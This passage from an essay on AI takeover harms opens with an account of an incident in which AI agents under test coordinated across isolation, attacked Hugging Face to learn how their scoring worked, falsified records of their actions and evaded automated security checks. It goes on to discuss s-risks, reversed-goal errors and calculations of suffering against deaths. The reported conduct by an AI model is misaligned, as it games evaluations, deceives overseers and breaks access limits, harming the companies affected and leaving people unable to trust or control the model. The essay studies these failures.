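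Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

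The agents worked hard to conceal their actions, but they were trying to fool the scoring program. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the false entries the investigators found were small tests, though they could have missed better forgeries. They also had to rely on AI to analyse most of the records, and it made mistakes.

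The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but very rarely about how to hide from people. Some recognised that the attack was unethical and a few refused to take part, but none tried to alert a human. The check they hoped to fool with false records wasn't part of OpenAI's version of the test.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. According to its technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July. Engineers fixed the weaknesses they had found, testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents built a new message board the next day.

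Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that even this alarm was triggered by a separate group of agents, which had found keys the first group had left behind. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't used them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

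The company then locked away the model responsible for most of the attack, paused some training and postponed its largest planned training run. It also extended its monitoring and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Commercial pressure continued, though. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported in late July that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington to push for the quick release of the company's latest model. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says the changes OpenAI announced a month later seemed like the least it could do.

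Smaller warnings had received less attention. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker that became known on 1 July. The security company Sysdig considers it the first documented case of an AI agent running ransomware attacks from start to finish, but most people working on AI policy missed the report.

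This pattern somewhat supports the worry that people learn little from mild failures. But the Hugging Face breach prompted a costly response without killing anyone, so a warning can have an effect without being a disaster. It is too early to know whether the new safeguards will work on more capable models.

### Why the breaches say little about superintelligence

The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were trying to take over the world. Their failure to hide from people is therefore weak evidence about an AI that has long-term goals and knows people could stop it. OpenAI had also switched off many of its usual safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

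Another problem is that people can learn only from the attempts they discover, and a more capable AI would leave fewer traces. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) argues that these agents could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on fooling human investigators. She doubts that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late. She feels that the attack is more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that relies on agents continuing to improve very quickly.

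The incident is better evidence about how people respond to warnings than about how a superintelligence would behave. OpenAI had the monitoring tools and received several alerts, but didn't understand them in time. A superintelligence could exploit the same weaknesses, even if it behaved nothing like the agents in July.

A failed attempt could also help the next one. Redwood Research argues that unauthorised cooperation among AIs not much more advanced than today's could leave behind compromised security systems or a lasting foothold inside an AI company. It could also spread harmful ideas to later models. The invented example treats the two rebellions as separate. If the weak AI's failure makes the strong AI more likely to win, the example overstates the value of a warning.

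## Could an AI keep people alive and suffering?

So far, death has limited how long people could suffer. If an AI kept people alive and prevented them from ageing, or let them have children, the suffering could last as long as the AI did.

Keeping people alive takes food, shelter and space, so an AI would need a reason to provide them. It might care slightly about people, as Christiano thinks possible, but then the survivors might live well. Survival would be worse than death only if the AI had a use for people's suffering or didn't mind causing it.

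In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky calls the danger of an AI keeping people alive and suffering a *hyperexistential risk*. He defines this as the risk of a "fate worse than death", meaning any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, a standard example of a goal people would find worthless.

The researcher Tobias Baumann sorts s-risks by cause, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* uses his categories. Suffering is *incidental* if it is a side effect of pursuing something else, *agential* if someone causes it on purpose, and *natural* if nobody causes it, like the suffering of wild animals. An AI that kept people alive could cause incidental or agential suffering.

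### Experiments on people or their copies

An AI might want to learn how minds and societies behave. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study their psychology in different situations, then delete them. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds *mind crime*. An AI might also simulate the evolution of life to work out whether it should expect to meet other civilisations.

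The AI might leave the suffering in its simulations, because removing it would take effort and could make the results less accurate. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to animal testing and past experiments on people who had not consented.

An AI's research on humans would harm people alive at the takeover only if the AI still had something to learn about humans, needed conscious subjects to learn it, and found living people or copies of them more useful than simpler models. Philosophers disagree about whether a digital copy could suffer and, if it could, whether its suffering would belong to the person it was copied from.

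An AI that experimented on living people might not need many subjects. If it kept 10,000 people for 40 years, they would suffer for at most 400,000 person-years in total. If everyone on Earth took six hours to die, the total would be 5.5 million person-years, more than ten times as much, although captivity would be far worse for each of the 10,000. Digital copies could raise the total much higher, because the AI could run as many as its computers allowed.

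### Goals that get people wrong

Developers train AI on human writing and feedback, so a misaligned AI might end up with goals that concern people. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two ways these goals could include harming them. Training might favour spite or vengefulness, much as evolution did in humans. An AI might also imitate the vengeful behaviour in its training data, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to do in 2023.

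An AI could also do great harm while trying to do good. Bostrom calls a future a *flawed realisation* if an AI gets human values mostly right but a flaw drastically changes the result. Sotala and Gloor worry that an AI that learned its values from people might give too much weight to beliefs that once justified suffering. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI with similar priorities could keep people healthy while enforcing rules that made them miserable.

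Such a goal would cause lasting suffering only if it required real people and survived the AI's own reflection, which Greenblatt thinks is unlikely. His 8 percent figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* for an AI that actively wants to kill or alter people is about deaths, so it doesn't indicate the likelihood of lasting suffering.

A chatbot's vengeful messages show that AI can imitate spite, but not that it has a lasting wish to hurt anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed the company to pass a test, which looks more like indifference than malice.

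A cruel person in control of an obedient AI could also keep people alive to suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually likely to seek power and unusually good at getting it. This would not be a takeover by a misaligned AI, and better alignment could make such abuse easier.

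### Threats between powerful agents

Suppose that one AI protects people and a rival AI wants some of its territory. The rival could threaten to make people suffer unless the protector gives way. If the rival always carries out a threat that fails, making one is worthwhile on average when

*p × G > (1 − p) × C,*

where *p* is the chance that the protector gives way, *G* is what the rival would gain, and *C* is what it would cost the rival to carry out the threat. If the cost is 1 percent of the gain, the threat is worth making whenever the protector has more than about a 1 percent chance of giving way. The rival could therefore profit from threats that nearly always failed, and people would suffer each time one did.

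If the protector could prove that it would never give way, *p* would be zero and the rival would have no reason to threaten it. The two AIs would also have good reason to make a deal, because both lose when a threat is carried out. But human wars happen even though a settlement would leave both sides better off, because each side may misjudge what the other would accept or doubt that the other would keep a promise. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects the causes of war between rational humans to apply to AIs too.

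This kind of threat works only against someone who cares about people. If every powerful AI were indifferent to humans, no AI could gain anything from another by hurting people. A rival might also find it easier to create new digital minds and threaten to hurt them instead. Living people would make better hostages only if the target of the threat cared about them in particular.

Sotala and Gloor point out that the same problem could affect a safety measure they favour. Developers could give an AI a simple fallback goal to pursue if its main goal turned out to be unsafe. But if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences could coerce the AI by creating suffering.

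### Almost getting it right

Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, worries about *near misses*, in which developers almost succeed in aligning an AI. He thinks some near misses could cause far more suffering than an AI with a goal unrelated to people.

In his simplest example, which he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect measure of how good each outcome is for humanity. Its developers tell it to make this number, *V*, as high as possible. Then an error reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −*V* instead. These invented scores show what happens:

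| Outcome | V | −V |
|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies quickly | −10 | 10 |
| People live on in misery | −100 | 100 |

The working AI would choose the first outcome, the faulty one would choose the last, and neither would choose a quick death. An AI that only wanted paperclips would ignore both columns and might kill everyone to get more metal.

Errors of this kind happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a language model that OpenAI meant to train to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made the training reward the model for producing as much of that text as possible. Tomasik adds a human example from the 2016 American presidential election, when a worker on Hillary Clinton's campaign was asked whether an email to its chairman, John Podesta, was genuine. He meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the account.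 A nonsensical answer would have done less damage than this nearly correct one.

SignFlip is a toy example, and Tomasik hopes it is unrealistic. Computers can correct random errors in their memory, and separate teams can check each other's work. A reversed goal would probably also make an AI behave badly early in training, when developers could still switch it off. The error would be much more dangerous if it happened after the AI had taken control, or if the AI understood that it should hide the result.

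In an example Tomasik considers slightly more realistic, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but it misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illnesses. Each mind would probably suffer much less than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering. The victims would mostly be new minds, though an AI that tried to make existing people happier could harm them in the same way.

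A near miss would be almost impossible if developers did no alignment research, because their AI wouldn't be aimed at human values, and impossible if their research succeeded perfectly. The risk must therefore peak somewhere in between, so more research could increase it at first and reduce it later. Nobody knows which side of the peak today's developers are on.

This is a reason to guard against near misses, but not necessarily to want less alignment research. Tomasik himself is unsure whether near misses would cause more suffering overall than indifferent AIs. An AI that had learned most human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of suffering, while an indifferent one would have no reason to avoid them in its simulations.

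### Why an indifferent AI would probably not do this

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". If Yudkowsky is right, the AI would have no reason to keep people alive in misery.

Yudkowsky argues that most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that "merely kills us". To do something worse, the AI would have to aim for or single out outcomes that people would find terrible, which he calls "a much smaller target". The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent s-risks, agrees that most possible goals place no value, positive or negative, on suffering.

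An AI that kept people alive might treat them well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decided to give humanity a future would have no reason to do it badly. It could make the best possible use of the resources it set aside for people, even if they were a tiny share of its total.

If an AI's goals have nothing to do with people, these arguments are good reasons to think lasting suffering is much less likely than death. They are weaker if training gives an AI goals that are close to human values. Developers try to make AI care about people, so if they fail, they may be more likely to produce an AI that cares about people in the wrong way than if they had picked its goals at random. Such an AI could use its resources very efficiently to give people a future they hated.

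### Designing AI so that errors are less terrible

Yudkowsky proposes that developers keep an AI's design as different as possible from any design that could lead to a fate worse than death. An AI with an exact representation of human values would break this rule, because reversing one sign would make it seek the worst outcome. It would also be easier to blackmail, because a blackmailer could work out the most effective threat from its values.

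One possible solution is for developers to give the AI a decoy by programming it to treat something harmless, such as a particular meaningless number written on paper, as the worst thing that could happen. If the AI's goal were reversed, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. A rival that wanted to blackmail the AI would threaten to write the number and would not need to hurt anyone.

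Yudkowsky explains that this wouldn't work. The AI would realise that nobody would bother to write the number if its goals didn't forbid it, so it would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. Developers could instead choose a harmless event that would sometimes happen anyway, which would give the AI a reason to keep the rule. But they would then have to balance the AI's goals carefully so that it didn't spend all its effort preventing that event.

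He thinks it would be better never to give an early AI a complete description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If people labelled outcomes to train it, they would give death and everything worse than death the same label. An error could still lead this AI to kill everyone, but its goals would not distinguish death from anything worse.

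Yudkowsky thinks developers can keep their designs further from fates worse than death than from ordinary extinction, because fates worse than death are rarer. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world would need only a few changes to become one that could destroy it. Developers can try to prevent those changes, just as engineers try to prevent the error that would make a calculator answer −34 instead of 34.

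This proposal is harder to apply to today's language models because they learn from so much human writing that they can already describe what people fear more than death. Developers could still avoid rewarding a model for telling such outcomes apart from death, which would keep the distinction out of its goals even if the model understood it. But then they couldn't train an early AI to pursue everything people value. Many people would accept that limit to avoid even a small chance of endless suffering.

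### How likely is it?

The published claims about probability cover different things, and none estimates the chance that people alive during an AI takeover would suffer for a long time.

| Source | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | About as likely as extinction | S-risks of all kinds, including harm to future minds |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Much less likely than extinction | The worst s-risks |
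| Tomasik | One in a million | An invented threshold for when an attempt to reduce suffering would backfire |
| *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* | 50% of people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction | Deaths after a takeover |

Sotala and Gloor support their claim with possible mechanisms and historical comparisons, not a calculation. They note that better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and that industrialisation led to factory farming. These examples show that new technology can greatly increase suffering when the people in charge don't care about the victims, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that doesn't need anyone alive.

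The Center on Long-Term Risk's claim may be compatible with this, since the worst s-risks are only some of the possible ones. The Center also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for s-risks.

Tomasik's figure comes from a thought experiment in which the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI designed to prevent suffering could remove at most that millionth, while the same AI with its goal reversed by an error would create the maximum. If the chance of that error were more than one in a million, designing the AI to oppose suffering would do more harm than good on average. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the error is.

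The chance that someone alive at the time of a takeover survives into lasting misery is the chance that they survive multiplied by the chance that survivors suffer severely for a long time. Greenblatt's figures suggest that the chance of survival is about 50 percent. If the chance of such suffering were 1 percent, the result would be 0.5 percent; if it were one in 10,000, the result would be 0.005 percent. None of the claims in the table helps to choose between these numbers. Greenblatt's figures also count some forced alterations as deaths, so the survival figure may leave out some of the worst cases.

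### Why most s-risk research is about other minds

Researchers who study s-risks mostly worry about minds that do not exist yet. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) identifies space colonisation, by humans or by a misaligned AI, as a major way suffering could reach a cosmic scale. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a quadrillion of those minds suffered, ten billion would be suffering, more than the number of people alive today.

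These minds could be workers that an AI designed for its own purposes. Pain helps animals avoid damage, and an AI might build something similar into its robots or software if that were the most efficient way to control them. Sotala and Gloor call these *suffering subroutines*. Nobody knows how simple a program could be and still suffer, so estimates of the number of suffering programs could be wrong by an enormous factor.

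An AI could kill every human in three seconds and then create trillions of suffering workers. This would be an enormous s-risk with almost no suffering before death. Or it could keep a million people in misery for 40 years and then let them die. Those 40 million person-years of suffering would be far too little to count as an s-risk.

Sotala and Gloor count among s-risks a future in which humanity survives but most people suffer enormously for most of their lives. They don't give that future its own probability, and a figure for s-risks in general could be high because of digital workers alone. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) leaves open whether a rogue AI would lead to more suffering than the alternatives, since a human-controlled civilisation could also create minds that suffer.

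## How bad is the suffering before death next to the deaths?

In most of the deadly scenarios, people's suffering ends when they die, so you can compare the suffering with the deaths. How much the suffering matters depends partly on why extinction would be bad, and philosophers disagree about that.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone over the course of a week, by means that people cannot understand. Torres doubts that this will happen, but uses the story to distinguish *going extinct*, the process in which people suffer and die, from *being extinct*, the state in which nobody is left. You could dread humanity's last week without thinking that a world without people would be bad, just as you could fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing.

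Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. People disagree about whether being extinct would make it any worse.

### Is the lost future worse than the deaths?

Torres mostly holds an *equivalence view*, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On this view, the harm of the week-long attack grows with every death and stops growing when the last person dies. Nothing bad would have happened if people everywhere freely chose not to have children and the last of them died comfortably of old age. Speed and pain therefore matter a great deal. If two AI catastrophes would kill the same eight billion people on the same day, one can be worse than the other only if it causes more suffering.

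On *further-loss views*, an extra harm begins when the last person dies. That harm might be the loss of all future happy lives, of answers to scientific questions, or of art and music. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" for everyone to refuse to have children, even though no one would die early.

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for the size of this loss in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because humanity could recover from the smaller one.

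Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, illustrates this with numbers. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, the future would contain ten billion billion years of human life. If the population took a thousand years to recover from the smaller war, that war would remove a little under 8,000 billion of those years. Killing everyone would remove more than a million times as many. If eight billion people suffered for ten years before they died, their suffering would total 80 billion person-years, less than a hundred-millionth of the years lost to extinction.

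Beckstead, Singer and Wage drew the same conclusion in their 2013 essay *Preventing human extinction*. They accepted that billions of people would probably die painfully, but wrote that this was "by far, not the worst thing" about extinction. They thought the worst thing was that there would be no future generations. Their example was the Toba supervolcano, which may have nearly wiped out our ancestors about 70,000 years ago. If it had, they argued, the suffering would have been trivial next to the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since.

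A reader objected that people who never exist have nothing to lose, unlike living people, who could lose everything. Beckstead and colleagues had tried to answer this by arguing that if you knowingly conceived a child who would suffer constantly and die young, you would harm that child. If existence can harm someone but never benefit anyone, having children looks wrong, because it always risks harming the child and the child gains nothing to offset that risk. This is a good reason to think that a happy life can benefit the person who lives it. It doesn't show that creating a happy person is as important as saving an existing one, and the calculation depends on something close to that.

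People can therefore disagree about the size of the further loss. In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky asks whether preventing extinction is more like saving the eight billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who might ever be born. Someone who mainly regrets the loss of art or science might not measure the further loss in lives at all, and could consider it smaller than the deaths.

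The future might also be bad. Pettigrew describes four possible futures, including one in which billions of people live in unremitting pain for a billion years. Efforts to secure a long happy future could also make a long miserable one slightly more likely. He shows that someone cautious enough to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might then prefer a quick end to humanity. He expects many people to find this troubling and looks for ways to resist it. If the expected future isn't good, losing it adds no further harm, and the suffering and deaths are again the main harm.

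Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include an AI that killed us. Other philosophers would include our descendants, even non-biological ones, if they mattered morally as much as we do. Someone who thought the AI was a worthy successor might see little loss in our disappearance beyond the deaths and suffering, so their case against the takeover would rest largely on those, as it does on an equivalence view.

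*Pro-extinctionists* think the world would be better without people, for example because life contains so much misery or because people destroy the natural world. Most of them still oppose any extinction that would cause suffering or cut lives short, so they too would condemn a violent takeover.

Most members of the public seem closer to Torres than to Parfit. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Among British participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order, only 23 percent thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was bigger than the step from 0 to 80. The figure rose to 47 percent when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, and to 77 percent when survival would lead to a long and wonderful future.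 Replacing death with infertility had a smaller effect among Americans, and it was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people usually focus on the immediate death and suffering.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that people considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but tended to consider both bad. Most imagined a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, and about as many imagined a sudden process as a gradual one. These surveys suggest that pain matters to people but is not their only concern. They didn't measure how much pain people would consider as bad as a death.

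### Does a painless death harm anyone?

In Yudkowsky's sudden attack, people have no warning and almost no time to feel anything. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus would have said that such a death does the victims no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument roughly as follows:

1. Only pleasant or painful experiences are good or bad for you in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for you only if it gives you such experiences.
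3. Being dead is not an experience, and it doesn't give you any.
4. Being dead is therefore neither good nor bad for you.

Epicurus's argument doesn't cover painful dying, because people experience it. If he was right, all the harm an AI could do to its victims by killing them would happen between the first symptom and death. A sudden death usually also hurts friends and family, but if everyone dies in the same second, nobody is left to grieve.

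Most philosophers who reject the argument attack the second step. In a 1970 essay, Thomas Nagel pointed out that something can be bad for you because of what it prevents. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain, even if it causes no pleasure. If the same drug made you sleep through your daughter's wedding, it would be bad for you because you would miss something good. In the same way, a painless death at 25 could be bad for someone who would otherwise have had decades of good life.

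This is the *deprivation view*. According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, philosophers have reached a consensus that it correctly describes how death harms people when it does. They still disagree about when the harm happens. It can't easily happen before you die, because you still have your life, or afterwards, because you no longer exist. One answer is that the harm needs no date, because your life as a whole contains less good than it would have if you had lived longer, and that is true at any time.

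The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that nobody minds not having existed before they were born, so nobody should mind not existing after they die. But death ends a life that may be good, and you can reasonably mind that without minding that the life didn't start sooner.

The deprivation view seems much more plausible to me than the claim that a painless massacre harms nobody.

 

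If the deprivation view is right, someone who dies in their sleep loses as many years as someone who dies after a week of illness, and a five-year-old usually loses far more than an eighty-year-old. The view also implies that death can do less harm, or even be a benefit, when the years ahead would have been miserable. Someone facing decades of hunger and fear under an AI's rule would lose less by dying early than someone whose life was going well.

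### Knowing that it is the end

People who know that everyone is about to die may suffer in ways that victims of other disasters don't. Torres calls this the *no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis*. In hard times, people comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. People facing extinction couldn't truthfully say that, and they may feel hopelessness and panic on top of their pain.

The idea dates back to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which follows the final survivors of a pandemic. Part of the hero's misery is his loneliness in an empty world. More recently, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that if people knew extinction was near, many would lose interest in much of what makes their lives worthwhile. A cancer researcher, for instance, might see no point in starting a 20-year project.

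This kind of suffering depends on how long people know what is coming, which may be much shorter than the harm itself. In the attack Yudkowsky describes, they never know. In *AI 2027*, they might know for a few hours. In the industrial decline Critch expects, people could watch it happen for years. The contented survivors in the *Taxonomy* story don't notice that they are dying out. A long warning could also have some value, since people could say goodbye or try to stop the catastrophe.

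### A rough calculation

On the deprivation view, you can compare the suffering before death with the years of life that death takes away:

*suffering ÷ life-years lost = (w × D) ÷ R*

Here *D* is the number of years people suffer before they die, and *R* is the number of years they would otherwise have lived after that. The severity, *w*, is 1 if a year of suffering is as bad as losing a year of healthy life, so you would have no preference between living through the year and being unconscious for all of it. If *w* is 2, you would give up a healthy year from another part of your life to be unconscious instead.

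World life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is about 31, so we assume that people would have lived another 43 years on average. The table is only an illustration, and *w* is an average over everyone and the whole period.

| Time from first harm to death | Suffering as a share of life-years lost, if w = 1 | w at which suffering equals life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.0000002% | About 450 million |
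| 6 hours | 0.002% | About 63,000 |
| 1 week | 0.04% | About 2,200 |
| 1 year | 2% | About 43 |
| 10 years | 30% | About 3.3 |

The last row uses 33 lost years instead of 43 because people live ten of their remaining 43 years before they die. Over shorter periods, this adjustment makes little difference.

If eight billion people died, they would lose about 344 billion years of life. A week of suffering beforehand at *w* = 1 would add the equivalent of about 0.15 billion years. Suffering that lasts only days or weeks is therefore a tiny part of the harm unless it is extraordinarily severe. At *w* = 1, the suffering would have to last about 21 years to be as bad as the loss of the remaining years of life.

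That doesn't mean a slow death is always worse than a quick one. Compare someone who dies today with someone who suffers for *D* years and then dies. The person who dies later has more time alive, so the slow death is worse by only

*(w − 1) × D.*

If *w* is less than 1, this number is negative and the slow death is better. Ten years at a severity of 0.5 are as bad as losing five healthy years, and the person then loses another 33 years by dying, for a total loss of 38. Someone who dies today loses 43. At a severity of 2, the total loss from the slow death would be 53.

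The comparison changes if the sudden attack comes at the end of a long covert phase. Someone who lives normally for ten years and then dies instantly loses only 33 years, which is better than either of the slow deaths. An AI that waits and then attacks suddenly could therefore do less harm to people alive today than one that starts a long decline now.

### Could pain be bad enough?

For a week of suffering to be as bad as the deaths, *w* would have to be about 2,200. That means you would be just as willing to die painlessly now as to go through that week and then live another 43 healthy years.

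Many patients make the opposite choice, accepting months of painful treatment for the chance of a few more years. Someone who would go through six months of it to gain ten good years is treating its severity as less than 21. However, their choice is weak evidence about the worst pain. Torres notes that some survivors of torture say that nothing in normal life compares to it. People who have never felt such pain may underestimate it, and people in the middle of it may be unable to give any weight to the years that would follow.

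Even people who die in agony rarely suffer at the worst level the whole time, because they sleep, lose consciousness or get some relief. If all the suffering in a week came in a single hour, that hour would need a severity of about 380,000 for the week to be as bad as the deaths. *w* is also an average over everyone, so the many people who died quickly would lower it.

Standard health statistics can't settle the question. The usual measure of disease burden, the disability-adjusted life year, weights each condition from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as being dead), so no pain can count as worse than death. *Towards opioid access without excess* argues more broadly that existing measures of death and illness largely ignore suffering.

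Pettigrew notes that some people think pain can be more intense than pleasure. This makes a severity well above 1 plausible, but the worst pain could be twice as intense as the greatest pleasure or a thousand times as intense, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which.

The philosopher Vinding argues in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that the worst suffering deserves priority over even the most intense pleasure imaginable. According to BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp suggests in a *New Statesman* article that perhaps no amount of pleasure can outweigh extreme agony. He adds that extinction may seem so bad partly because people fail to recognise how awful such agony is.

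If they are right, even a few hours of extreme agony could matter more than all the good years that everyone loses, which would make the way people die far more important than the calculation suggests. But taken literally, their view also implies that torturing one person is worse than painlessly killing eight billion, if the only thing wrong with killing is the loss of a good life. Someone who gives priority to extreme suffering could avoid this by saying that people have a right not to be killed, but they would then be counting the deaths as a serious harm again.

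### The suffering people would have had anyway

All eight billion people alive today will die even if AI never harms anyone. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many of them will die horribly or too early. To find how much suffering a takeover adds, you have to subtract the suffering that would have happened without it.

The best figures on suffering before death come from research on *serious health-related suffering*, a measure developed by a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*. It covers suffering from illness or injury that interferes with people's lives and that they can't relieve without medical help. About 25 million people a year die with it, according to *Past trends and future projections of palliative care needs in Chile*, and that number could almost double by 2060. *Access to palliative care* cites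 a World Health Organization estimate of 56.4 million deaths in 2015. The two figures may not cover the same year, but they suggest that about 44 percent of deaths involve serious suffering. At that rate, roughly 3.5 billion of the people alive today would die with serious suffering even without an AI takeover.

Even without a catastrophe, many people would get little relief from suffering before they die. About 40 million people need palliative care each year, and only about 14 percent of them can get it. A catastrophe could still be worse for each victim, because hospitals might run out of painkillers or stop working.

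Counting everyone who suffers, not only those who die, gives a rough idea of how long the suffering lasts. *Evaluating the measurement properties of the Hindi Integrated Palliative Care Outcome Scale* reports that serious health-related suffering affected over 73 million people in 2021, or about 0.9 percent of humanity. If that rate continued for 43 years, the average person would suffer this way for up to 20 weeks in that time. The true average could be much lower, because many of those 73 million didn't suffer for the whole year.

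An attack that caused everyone a week of similar suffering before killing them might therefore result in less total suffering than if they had lived. This would be even more likely if the total included other kinds of suffering. Torres cites figures of 280 million people with depression and 735 million who are malnourished. At today's rate, the average person would spend about a year and a half of their remaining life depressed.

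If suffering were all that mattered, a fast takeover could then look like an improvement. Most people would see this as a reason to count the loss of life too. The calculation counts the 43 lost years as healthy, though some would have included illness and pain. You can allow for this by reducing the value of those years or by subtracting the suffering the takeover prevents from the harm it does, but doing both would count the same suffering twice.

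If the decline lasted several years, subtracting ordinary suffering would hardly change the result. Even at a severity of 0.5, ten years of decline would be far worse than 20 weeks of serious illness.

### What about animals?

Including animals could change the total by more than any of these adjustments. More than 20 billion chickens are alive on farms at any one time. Nobody knows how much a chicken's suffering should count relative to a human's, but if, for illustration, a year of a farmed chicken's suffering counted 1 percent as much as a human year at *w* = 1, chickens would suffer the equivalent of 200 million human years every year. This is more than the 150 million person-years from a week in which all of humanity suffered.

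A takeover that killed only humans would end farming. Billions of caged animals would die of hunger or thirst within days or weeks, but nobody would breed more of them. If farmed animals' lives contain more pain than pleasure, the reduction in animal suffering could exceed the suffering the takeover caused people.

If an AI's industry heated the planet until almost nothing could live on it, wild animals would die too. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* argues that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how the extinction would happen, and that the end of all life could even be good if life is currently mostly suffering. If wild animals' lives are mostly good, their deaths would be an enormous additional loss. Suffering among wild animals could also last much longer than the human part of the catastrophe.

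So to judge a takeover, someone who gives animals even a little weight needs to know how quickly people die, what happens to farms, forests and oceans, and whether the animals in them have lives worth living.

### How much risk would a faster death be worth?

One way to see how much the interval matters is to ask what you would give up to remove it. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that an AI will kill everyone, which is Greenblatt's estimate for extinction after a takeover. You can make the deaths instant without changing their date, but only by making them more likely. The most you should accept is

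*25% × (1 + wD ÷ R),*

up to a limit of 100 percent. The table leaves out animals and the suffering people would have had anyway. Its first row adds Pettigrew's ten billion billion years of future life to the years lost.

| What you count | Highest chance to accept to avoid a week of suffering | Highest chance to accept to avoid ten years of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, suffering at w = 1 and a vast good future | 25% | 25% |
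| Deaths and suffering at w = 1 | 25.01% | 33% |
| Deaths and suffering at w = 10 | 25.1% | 100% |
| Deaths and suffering at w = 100 | 26% | 100% |
| Only suffering | 100% | 100% |

If you expect a vast and good future, the suffering before death is negligible by comparison, and almost any reduction in the chance of extinction is worth more than a gentler death. If you agree with Epicurus that being dead harms nobody, or with Vinding that extreme suffering takes priority, that suffering can be decisive even when it is short. People who count both the deaths and the suffering have little reason to accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid a terrible week, but they could have a strong reason to accept it to avoid a terrible decade.

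## Do AI risk assessments count suffering before death?

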